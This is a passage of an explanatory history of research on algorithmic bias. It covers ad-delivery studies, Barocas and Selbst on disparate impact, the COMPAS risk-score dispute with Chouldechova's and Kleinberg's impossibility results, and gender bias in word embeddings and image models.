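She used a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the wording were unrelated to the name. On Reuters, 53% of all the advertisements mentioned arrest, so the expected count for black-identifying names was about 260 of 488, but the actual count was 291. The chi-square value was 14.32, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. On Google the value was 7.71, which would arise by chance less than once in 100 times.

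Sweeney also applied the four-fifths rule, although it is meant for employment. On Reuters, the share of neutral advertisements for black-identifying names was 77% of the share for white-identifying names, just below the rule's 80% limit. On Google, it was 40%. These percentages leave out a larger difference on Google, where black-identifying names made up 38% of the searches but drew 85% of Instant Checkmate's advertisements.

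The Reuters result is less certain than the chi-square value suggests. The test treats every advertisement as an independent observation, but results for people with the same first name may have a common cause. The white-identifying name "Dustin" brought up an arrest advertisement 81% of the time, and the black-identifying name "Imani" only 25%. The overall gap between black-identifying and white-identifying names was much clearer among the professionals (63% against 47%) than among the people from social media (57% against 51%), where chance could easily explain it.

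Sweeney could not tell what caused the difference. An advertiser could give Google several texts for the same name, and Google showed them equally often at first, then favoured whichever got the most clicks. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest texts for black-identifying names. Or it might have supplied the same texts for everyone, but people clicked on the arrest texts more often when the name sounded black, so that Google's algorithm reproduced the public's prejudice without anyone at either company intending it. Google also stored recently used advertisements to deliver them faster, which could have contributed. The founders of Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that they assigned texts by groups of last names, not first names, but last names also differ by race.

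### An experiment with simulated users

Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta ran a more controlled test, reported in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) and formally published in 2015. They used software to simulate 1,000 web users and randomly set half to male and half to female on the page where Google let people view and edit the information it held about them. All the simulated users then visited the same job sites, and the software recorded which advertisements they were shown on a news site. Advertisements for a coaching service that promised executive jobs paying more than $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the users set to male and 318 times for those set to female.

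Because the researchers assigned the sexes at random and kept everything else the same, they could conclude that the setting had caused the difference. Collier had used a similar method at St George's when he changed two entries on an applicant's form. But the researchers could not see inside Google's system, so they did not know why the setting had this effect. The advertiser might have asked Google to show the advertisement to men, or other advertisers might have outbid it to reach women.

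*Discrimination through optimization* (2019), a later study of Facebook, separated these explanations better because the researchers bought the advertisements themselves. They requested the same audience for several job advertisements, but Facebook showed those for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and those for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female. The skew therefore arose in Facebook's delivery of the advertisements. This makes an explanation based on Google's algorithm more plausible in the case of Instant Checkmate, but does not establish it.

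### Six routes to discrimination

Meanwhile, Solon Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst were studying how American employment law would apply to such systems. Their article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), was already circulating in 2014, when James Grimmelmann praised it in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. The article explained to lawyers six ways data mining can discriminate, often without anyone intending it.

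Two of them, the choice of what to predict and labels that record prejudice, already appear in the invented employer's model. Barocas and Selbst add that even accurate labels can reflect the effects of prejudice. If a hostile workplace makes people perform worse, an accurate record of their performance will count against similar applicants.

A third route is a skewed sample. An employer that has hired few older workers has few examples of older workers who did well. If their backgrounds differ from those of successful younger workers, the model will not learn that those backgrounds can also predict success. Barocas pointed out in the lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) that the problem can also sustain itself. If the model leads a company to avoid a group, members of that group never get the chance to show that the prediction was wrong.

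The fourth is a set of features that is too coarse. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which may be a weak indicator of the person's skills. Members of some protected groups are less likely to have attended such universities, so employers overlook good candidates from those groups more often. More detailed information would help, but it costs more to collect than the name of a university.

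The fifth route is proxies, such as Evolv's measure of distance from work. The last is masking, in which an employer deliberately uses any of the other routes to hide its prejudice. Barocas and Selbst considered masking the least pressing problem, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such a complicated method.

### What employment law would excuse

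When an employer has to show that a practice is job-related, many courts accept a statistical correlation with job performance as evidence. Data mining is a search for such correlations, so a model that predicts performance accurately will often count as job-related, even if it excludes most of a protected group.

Barocas and Selbst thought that the law should, in theory, deal better with inaccurate models, but they expected many of these to survive legal challenges too. A model trained on prejudiced labels still passes standard tests. A plaintiff could propose a corrected model as the less discriminatory alternative, but the employer is liable only if it refuses the alternative, which it can hardly do if nobody knows how to make the correction. Many employers also buy their software from another company and cannot change it. Courts could require a practice to be strictly necessary, but Barocas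 and Selbst thought this would almost end the use of data mining in hiring.

Barocas and Selbst traced the difficulty to a disagreement about what discrimination law is for. Some lawyers think it should stop decision-makers from classifying people by race or sex, while others think it should improve the position of groups that society has kept down. The two aims conflict when an accurate model disadvantages a group because of earlier injustice, since correcting the result may require taking group membership into account. They also reminded the EEOC that employers can do more than choose between applicants. A more family-friendly workplace or better training could change who succeeds in the job, making the model's predictions wrong.

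### Replies from legal scholars

Some legal scholars think Title VII reaches further than court decisions suggest. The statute also forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" people in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex. These scholars think this language directly prohibits a scoring system that worsens inequality, and that courts need not apply the tests they developed for written exams.

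*Applying Old Rules to New Tools* accepts that the current doctrine fits algorithmic hiring badly and proposes that courts change how they assess the evidence, by asking whether relying on a correlation is reasonable. With enough data, almost any correlation is statistically significant. In data on 100,000 people, a correlation of 0.01 would arise by chance less than one time in 500, but it explains only one ten-thousandth of the variation in performance.

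Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, argues that neither blocking sensitive information nor leaving it in the training data prevents discrimination, so the law should encourage employers to alter the data before training. Kamiran and Calders had shown that this could work, and Feldman and colleagues had proposed another way to do it. The lawyers Žliobaitė consulted still wanted protected attributes removed, although her early results suggested that a developer needs them during training to measure how much of a gap between groups is unjustified.

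In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic about detecting discrimination. A manager who discriminates can give a false reason or may not know the real one. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the training data and the outcome it was built to predict, and test how its scores change when they alter an applicant's details. But this works only if the law requires companies to keep these records and make them available.

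In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, Selbst and Barocas (2022) later proposed a way around employment law, arguing that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act against discriminatory AI. Most discrimination law applies to the employer or lender that makes a decision, but the commission could also pursue the company that sold the software. It could also act on consumer products that work less well for some groups. But the proposal depends on the commission's willingness to act, and by 2026 the federal government was retreating from disparate impact enforcement.

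## The dispute over criminal risk scores, 2016

By 2016 many American courts used risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again, to help decide bail, parole and even sentences. Few researchers had checked the scores for racial bias. Reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, tested COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a widely used tool made by the company Northpointe, and published the results as *Machine Bias* (2016). The story compares two people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The software rated Brisha Borden, who is black, a high risk and Vernon Prater, who is white, a low risk. Borden was not charged again, while Prater was later serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

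### What the reporters measured

The reporters also analysed thousands of scores, because two people can't establish a pattern. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Florida's open-records law required the Broward County sheriff to release the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release at that stage. They then looked up later arrests by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors.

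COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
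|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Share of those rated medium or high who were rearrested | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

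Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high rating. The false negative rate, which is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had rated low risk, was much higher for white defendants than for black ones. When the reporters counted only high scores as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white ones, and the ratio between them grew. Northpointe's separate score for violent crime had false positive rates of 38% for black defendants and 18% for white ones.

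Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had found a similar pattern in a different risk tool in 2006, using a sample of 532 men on a work-release programme. ProPublica followed his method but had far more cases. It also published its data, so anyone who doubted the story could reanalyse them, and several people soon did. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, called those data perhaps the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness.

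### The replies

Northpointe looked at the last row of the table. When the tool rated someone medium or high, the chance of a later arrest was about the same for both races, and slightly higher for black defendants. The company also complained that the reporters had not mentioned overall accuracy, which was similar for the two groups, at about 64% for black defendants and 67% for white ones.

The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in the journal *Federal Probation*. They reanalysed 5,278 of the same defendants, all black or white. They said they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing, but they worried that courts would abandon such tools and return to unaided human judgement, which decades of research had found to be a worse predictor.

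They first asked how often a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. The answer was 69% of the time for white defendants and 70% for black ones. A tool that guessed at random would manage 50%. They then asked whether a given score went with the same rate of arrest in both groups. The preprint of the article gives these rates:

| COMPAS rating | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
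|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The scores were therefore roughly calibrated, though the tool slightly underestimated the arrest rate of black defendants. Flores and colleagues also found that race did not significantly improve the forecast once they knew a defendant's score, age and sex. This is essentially the test that Cleary applied to the SAT in 1966, and both tests depend on the recorded outcome being unbiased.

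Flores and colleagues also rightly criticized the reporters for relying partly on a result with a p-value of 0.0578 to claim that the score performed differently for the two races. Chance alone would produce a difference that large almost 6% of the time, which is weak evidence in a sample of more than 10,000 people. Their objection that Northpointe had designed the scores for people on probation or parole, rather than people awaiting trial, was weaker. Broward County used the scores before trial, and Friedman and Nissenbaum had argued in 1996 that bias is a property of a system in use.

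A third objection was to combining the medium and high ratings, but doing so turned out to make little difference. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tried every possible cut-off and found that the error rates remained unequal.

### Why both sides' figures could be right

The two sides reported different fractions from the same table, and Chouldechova showed how these fractions depend on each other. Let p be a group's base rate, here the share rearrested. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are rearrested. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates.

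In a group of N people, pN are rearrested, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every flagged person who is rearrested, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged people who are not. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. There are (1 − p)N people who are not rearrested, so dividing by that number gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Take an invented tool with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both groups:

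| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 600 |
| Rearrested | 300 (50%) | 240 (40%) |
| Rearrested and flagged | 195 | 156 |
| Not rearrested but flagged | 130 | 104 |
| PPV | 195/325 = 60% | 156/260 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 130/300 = 43% | 104/360 = 29% |

A judge can trust a flag equally for both groups, but a person who will not be rearrested is still much more likely to be flagged if they belong to group A. More people in group A are rearrested, so the tool has more people to flag correctly, and at a PPV of 60% every three correct flags come with two wrong ones. Group A's wrong flags are also spread over fewer people, because fewer of its members are not rearrested.

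In the Broward data, the base rates of rearrest were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable if a flag was to mean the same likelihood of rearrest for both races. The difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the tool also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who were rearrested (72%, against 52% for white defendants).

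Chouldechova calculated that if Northpointe lowered the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level, while keeping their PPV at the white level too, the tool would miss about 70% of the black defendants who went on to be rearrested, compared with 28% in the actual data. She thought it might be better in some cases to let the PPVs differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

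### Which fraction matters

The case for looking at false positive rates is clearest when a flag brings punishment. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives the longest permitted sentence to people flagged as high risk and the shortest to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is then

(longest sentence − shortest sentence) × (difference in false positive rates)

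With Broward's rates and a sentencing range of one year, black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not be. If a high score instead brings extra help, as with a federal tool used to plan supervision after conviction, a mistaken high score may benefit the person who receives it.

Longer criminal records did not fully explain the difference. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

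One argument for calibration is that a judge should be able to read a score the same way for every race. If a 7 meant a 60% risk for one race and a 45% risk for the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. False positive rates are also a flawed measure of fairness because they depend on who is in the group. Suppose police in the invented example arrest another 150 members of group A for trivial reasons. The tool rates them all low risk, and none is rearrested. Group A's false positive rate falls from 130/300 to 130/450, or 29%, the same as group B's. The tool now passes the test, although it treats none of the original 600 people any better and the police have treated 150 more people badly.

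### The incompatibility theorem

The identity covers tools that sort people into two classes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70% turn out to be positive cases (in this setting, people who are rearrested).
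2. Balance for the negative class: people who are not rearrested have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: people who are rearrested have the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions extend the requirement of equal false positive and false negative rates to scores with many values. The theorem is that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

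The proof is short. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who are rearrested, so the average score equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who are not rearrested and y the average score of those who are. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which means x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. Suppose y is 0.6 in both. In a group with a base rate of 50%, x must be 0.4, but in a group with a base rate of 40%, it must be 0.27. x can be the same in both groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0.

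Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the situation is close to one of the two exceptions. The result holds for any method of assigning scores, including a panel of human experts, so replacing COMPAS with judges' own estimates of risk would not avoid the conflict. Even when base rates are equal, a method that meets all three conditions may not be useful. In their example, everyone receives the same score, which meets the conditions, but a judge cannot use the scores to tell who is more dangerous.

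Darlington had derived in 1971 a similar conflict between definitions of test fairness, but in 2016 the conflict explained a public argument about a product in use.

### Equalized odds

Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a definition of fairness, equalized odds, that does not require calibration. A predictor satisfies equalized odds if, among people with the same actual outcome, its predictions do not depend on group. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means that false positive rates and false negative rates are each equal across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to people with the good outcome. In lending, for example, people who would repay must have the same chance of getting a loan regardless of group.

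In 1976, Petersen and Novick considered and rejected much the same requirement as equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues preferred equalized odds to equal acceptance rates because it always allows a perfect predictor. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender that must accept equal shares of both has to reject some applicants who would repay or accept some who would not. Under equalized odds, a lender that could predict repayment perfectly would not have to do either.

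Their method changes how an institution turns a trained model's scores into decisions, without changing the model. It gives each group its own cut-off and, where that is not enough to equalise the error rates, assigns some people at random. For example, if a court had only two COMPAS categories, low risk and medium or high risk, it would need random assignment. On ProPublica's counts, it could equalise both error rates by randomly relabelling about 15% of the black defendants rated medium or high risk as low risk, and about 19% of the white defendants rated low risk as medium or high risk. Both groups would then have false positive and false negative rates of about 38%.

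Few courts would want to do this. It would give about 310 white defendants a worse rating based only on their race and chance. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of black defendants but only 51% of white defendants would later be arrested. Separate cut-offs on the full 10-point score would need less randomness, but a court would still have to consider race in each decision.

Hardt and colleagues saw an advantage in the accuracy lost under equalized odds. A predictor that meets the requirement can do no better overall than it does for the group it predicts worst, so a company that wants accurate predictions has a reason to collect better information about that group. Without the requirement, the group bears the burden of the errors.

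### Errors in the evidence

In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica wrote that one of its main analyses had included only people with two full years of data. Three years later Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission working independently of his job, found that the two-year file did not follow this rule. The reporters had collected arrests up to the end of March 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of records. The reporters had removed people scored after that date who had not been rearrested but kept those who had, so the file wrongly included 998 people.

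| | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years, all defendants | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Rearrested, black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Rearrested, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| PPV, black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| PPV, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The mistake does not affect the main finding. The false positive rate counts only people who were not rearrested, and all the extra people had been rearrested. The false negative rates hardly changed either, because COMPAS had given the extra people much the same scores as other people who were rearrested. Correcting the mistake did change the figures Northpointe relied on. The PPV is lower for both races, and the gap between them is about six points instead of four. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues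 had noticed the error, and by 2019 many researchers had tested new methods on the uncorrected file.

Critics also challenged the claim that race itself affected the scores. The reporters had calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score, even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that the adjustment for age was wrong. The reporters had sorted defendants into three age bands, but the score seems to fall with every year of age, and fastest among the young.

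Northpointe keeps its exact formula secret, so Rudin and colleagues had to work out the effect of age indirectly. They reasoned that the lowest score at any age should belong to someone with no criminal history and no other risk factors. A graph of these lowest scores against age was a curve, whereas Northpointe's documentation implied that the formula treated every year of age alike, which would produce a straight line. In an earlier version of the work, Rudin and colleagues estimated that each extra year lowers the raw score by 0.056 up to about age 33, and by only 0.021 after 50.

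After subtracting this curve from the scores, they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history. The caution is warranted because the data included none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that are used in the general score, and some of those could easily be proxies for race. One item is about how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage.

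They found that a rule using only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, even though it has no secret formula and no question about poverty. Unequal error rates alone therefore can't show whether a tool uses race or a close substitute for it.

Most of this research compared only black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) presented evidence of a disparate impact on Hispanic defendants as well.

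### Arrests and crimes

Every figure in the dispute is based on arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, both the calibration results and the error rates may be misleading.

Suppose that 360 of the 600 people in each of the invented groups A and B reoffend, but police catch 300 of them in group A and 240 in group B. The base rates measured by arrests would be 50% and 40%, as before, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A tool calibrated to arrests would rate group A as more dangerous. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that arrest is a limited measure of reoffending, and that differences in arrest rates depend on the justice system as well as the defendants. They nonetheless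 concluded that the higher average scores of black defendants reflected "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism", which arrest records cannot establish.

### What COMPAS shows about bias in data

The public evidence does not establish that COMPAS learned racial prejudice from its training data, though later accounts often describe it that way. Rudin and colleagues point out that COMPAS came from years of theoretical and statistical work by criminologists, not from modern machine learning. According to the documentation they examined, it computes a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as criminal involvement and substance abuse. Race is not among these inputs. Outsiders don't know the weights or which records, if any, Northpointe used to set them.

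Even the number of inputs caused confusion. ProPublica reported that the scores came from 137 questions, and other researchers repeated the figure. In 2018 the company, by then called equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those questions assess a defendant's needs and are not used to calculate the risk score.

Hardt and colleagues proved that there is a limit to what outsiders can learn from results alone. They described two hypothetical scores. One uses something closely tied to a person's group but otherwise unrelated to the outcome, such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only income, which directly affects whether the person repays a loan and happens to differ between the groups. Many people would call the first score discriminatory and the second acceptable. Yet both can produce exactly the same pattern of scores, groups and outcomes,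 so no test based on those three things can distinguish them. Having the other features does not help without some knowledge of what causes what. The reporters had scores, races, arrests and a few facts about each defendant, so they could show that the errors were unequal but not why.

Even without access to the formula, it is clear that a score calibrated to arrests in both groups must give higher predictions, on average, to the group with more recorded arrests. Northpointe defended its scores on the grounds that they matched the arrest records of both races, but that match is also the reason to expect the scores to repeat any bias in those records. How much bias the Broward records contain can't be determined from the file.

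Computer scientists who used the file to test new methods often ignored this. Michelle Bao and colleagues argued in "It's COMPASlicated" (2021) that such datasets contain many measurement errors and biases, and that researchers treated them as neutral benchmarks without considering how courts work. A method that equalises error rates on the Broward file equalises errors in predicting arrests, but whether defendants would be treated more fairly also depends on how the police made those arrests and what judges do with the scores.

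## Language and image models repeat the patterns in their data, 2016 to 2019

Researchers who studied language and images had an easier task than the outsiders who tried to analyse COMPAS. Anyone could download many of the most widely used models and datasets and compare a model's output with its training data. Several companies also sold access to face classifiers, which researchers could test by sending in photographs.

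### The technical meaning of "dataset bias"

Computer vision researchers already used the phrase "dataset bias", without implying a moral judgment. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, applied it to collections of photographs that do not represent the visual world. They trained a program on 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known collections and had it guess which collection a new image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. When they cropped images from five collections to show only cars, the program was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. One collection had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

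Such patterns matter when a program is used on images from outside the collection it learned from. Torralba and Efros scored car recognisers by average precision, which is high when a program ranks images that contain a car above images that don't. Across six collections, the recognisers averaged 53.4% on new images from their own collection and 27.5% on images from the others. A collection also has to include examples of what is not a car, and these were often too narrow. A year later, *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) described the problem as well known and proposed a model that learns what all the collections have in common separately from what is specific to each.

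An image recognition program can work badly on whatever its training photographs leave out. This is unfair when the program works badly for people who were left out, but not when it misses cars photographed from behind.

### Analogies in word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that occur near it. We can picture each list as an arrow. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point opposite ways. The difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by arithmetic.

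In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular embedding that represents each of 3 million words and phrases from Google News with 300 numbers. The embedding contained gender stereotypes, even though professional journalists wrote much of the text. Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" turns "king" into "queen", but it also turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker".

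To find out how common such results were, they had a program search for pairs of words, x and y, that differ in the way "she" differs from "he":

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if x and y are fairly close in meaning, and 0 otherwise

Ten American crowdworkers judged each of the 150 best pairs. At least five of the ten called the pair appropriate in 72 cases, such as queen–king, and stereotyped in 29 (19%), such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry.

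A simple count of word pairs would have linked "nurse" more closely to "male", because "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse". Writers tend to mention a nurse's gender when it is unusual. The embedding places "nurse" closer to "female" because it draws on all the words that occur around "nurse".

### Removing a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues then tried to remove the stereotypes. They took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as she–he and mother–father, and calculated the single direction that best summarised them. Call this direction g, an arrow of length 1. The product w · g, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, is how far a word w lies along it. For every word that should be neutral, they removed that part:

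new w = w − (w · g) g, rescaled to length 1

Bolukbasi and colleagues also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" would be equally close to both. Words that are gendered by definition kept their gender, though Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that choosing those words was partly subjective.

After the repair, crowdworkers judged only 6% of the top 150 pairs stereotyped, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning. But the improvement in the analogies follows partly from the method itself. If two words have no gender component, the difference between them has none either, so the scoring formula gives the pair zero.

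The best-known of the original analogies are also weaker evidence than they look. To solve "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the standard method starts from "doctor", subtracts "he", adds "she" and finds the nearest word. That word is often "doctor" itself, so the method excludes it, as Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix. The original embedding produced "nurse", which may only have been the nearest word after "doctor". But the exclusion doesn't fully explain "nurse", because "physician" was also allowed and became the answer once the gender direction was removed.

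Bolukbasi and colleagues also found evidence that does not depend on analogies, by ranking occupations by their position between "she" and "he". This ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, and 0.81 with the ranking from an embedding trained on web pages by a different method.

Bolukbasi and colleagues described a hypothetical search for computer science students in which an embedding ranks John's page above Mary's, although the pages differ only in the name. They did not show that a product had harmed anyone.

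### The association test

In a 2017 *Science* paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used a test from psychology instead of analogies. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can. They are much quicker at labeling flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than at doing the reverse, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how closely people associate the ideas.

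The version for embeddings replaces speed with cosine similarity. It compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w,

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The test then compares the two target sets:

effect size d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words)

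These invented numbers show how it works:

| Target word | Average cosine with male words | Average cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| programmer (X) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| engineer (X) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| nurse (Y) | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| librarian (Y) | 0.21 | 0.25 | −0.04 |

The average of s is 0.08 in X and −0.06 in Y, a difference of 0.14. Dividing this by the standard deviation, 0.073, gives a d of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. To check whether chance could explain the result, the test divides the target words into two equal sets in other ways and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words can be divided in only six ways, too few to rule out chance, but 16 words can be divided in 12,870 ways.

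Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a ready-made embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, using word lists from earlier studies of people. These are their main results:

| Association | d in people | d in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
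| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science with male words, arts with female | 1.47 | 1.24 |

They found every association they looked for. They also tested the names from the callback experiment that Sweeney had drawn on for her list. The white-sounding names were closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 on two word lists.

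The two columns of figures are not directly comparable because the "subjects" in the embedding are words, not people. A large d means only that the test separates the two sets of words cleanly, not that the difference in similarity is large. If every value of s in the invented example were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.9. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution about such results, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and co-authors that the test systematically overestimates bias.

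### Accurate associations

Caliskan and colleagues also compared the embedding with employment statistics. For 50 American occupations, they calculated how much closer each occupation's name was to female words than to male ones. This measure had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015.

So the embedding had learned a fact about the workforce as well as stereotypes. The association is accurate as a description, but that does not justify a résumé screener using it to favour men for engineering jobs. Caliskan and colleagues used "bias" for any such learned expectation, including harmless ones about flowers, and called a bias "stereotyped" if it came from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour.

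*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), a draft of the paper published the following year, argued that no algorithm could pick out which regularities in language are prejudices, because they are prejudices by virtue of their consequences. It concluded that developers could compensate for prejudice but never entirely eliminate it. The published version dropped "necessarily" from the title. The experiments show that the word embeddings tested contain human biases, but not that every possible embedding must.

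### What the repair left behind

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had repaired. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly towards each sex before the repair and had a program sort all 1,000 into two clusters by similarity, without giving it the words' original leanings. The clusters matched the original division for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the repair. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 gendered words to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the repair. An embedding that other researchers had designed to keep gender in a single removable number did no better overall, with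 85.6% in the first test and 96.5% in the second.

Gonen and Goldberg describe a résumé classifier that never sees an applicant's sex but learns from biased past decisions. Even with a repaired embedding, it could favour men by relying on words that men use more often. The invented employer had the same problem after deleting the group column.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this kind of indirect association. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". They also pointed out that two words that lean male, such as "mathematician" and "geometry", can be similar for reasons unrelated to gender. Some of the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found must also reflect ordinary meaning, so the 92.5% figure shows that the repair left gender information in the embedding but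 doesn't measure how much prejudice remains.

### Image models that widen a gap

An embedding can reflect the text it learned from without exaggerating it. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) asked whether image models exaggerate the patterns in their data. They used two public image collections, imSitu and MS-COCO. Each imSitu image has labels for an activity and the person doing it. MS-COCO images have labels for objects and captions that often mention a man or a woman.

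For each activity or object, they calculated the share of images that showed a woman or a man:

skew towards women = images with a woman / images with a woman or a man

They calculated the same share from a trained model's labels for new images. Amplification is the share in the model's labels minus the share in the training images, for whichever sex was more common in the training images. The new images came from the same collection, so amplification would be near zero if the model labelled them accurately.

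Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training images, but 84% in the model's labels. Suppose 100 new photographs show 66 women and 34 men cooking, and the model recognises the activity in all of them. To label 84 people as women, it must mislabel at least 18 of the men.

| | imSitu (activities) | MS-COCO (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Average amplification | 5.0 points | 3.6 points |
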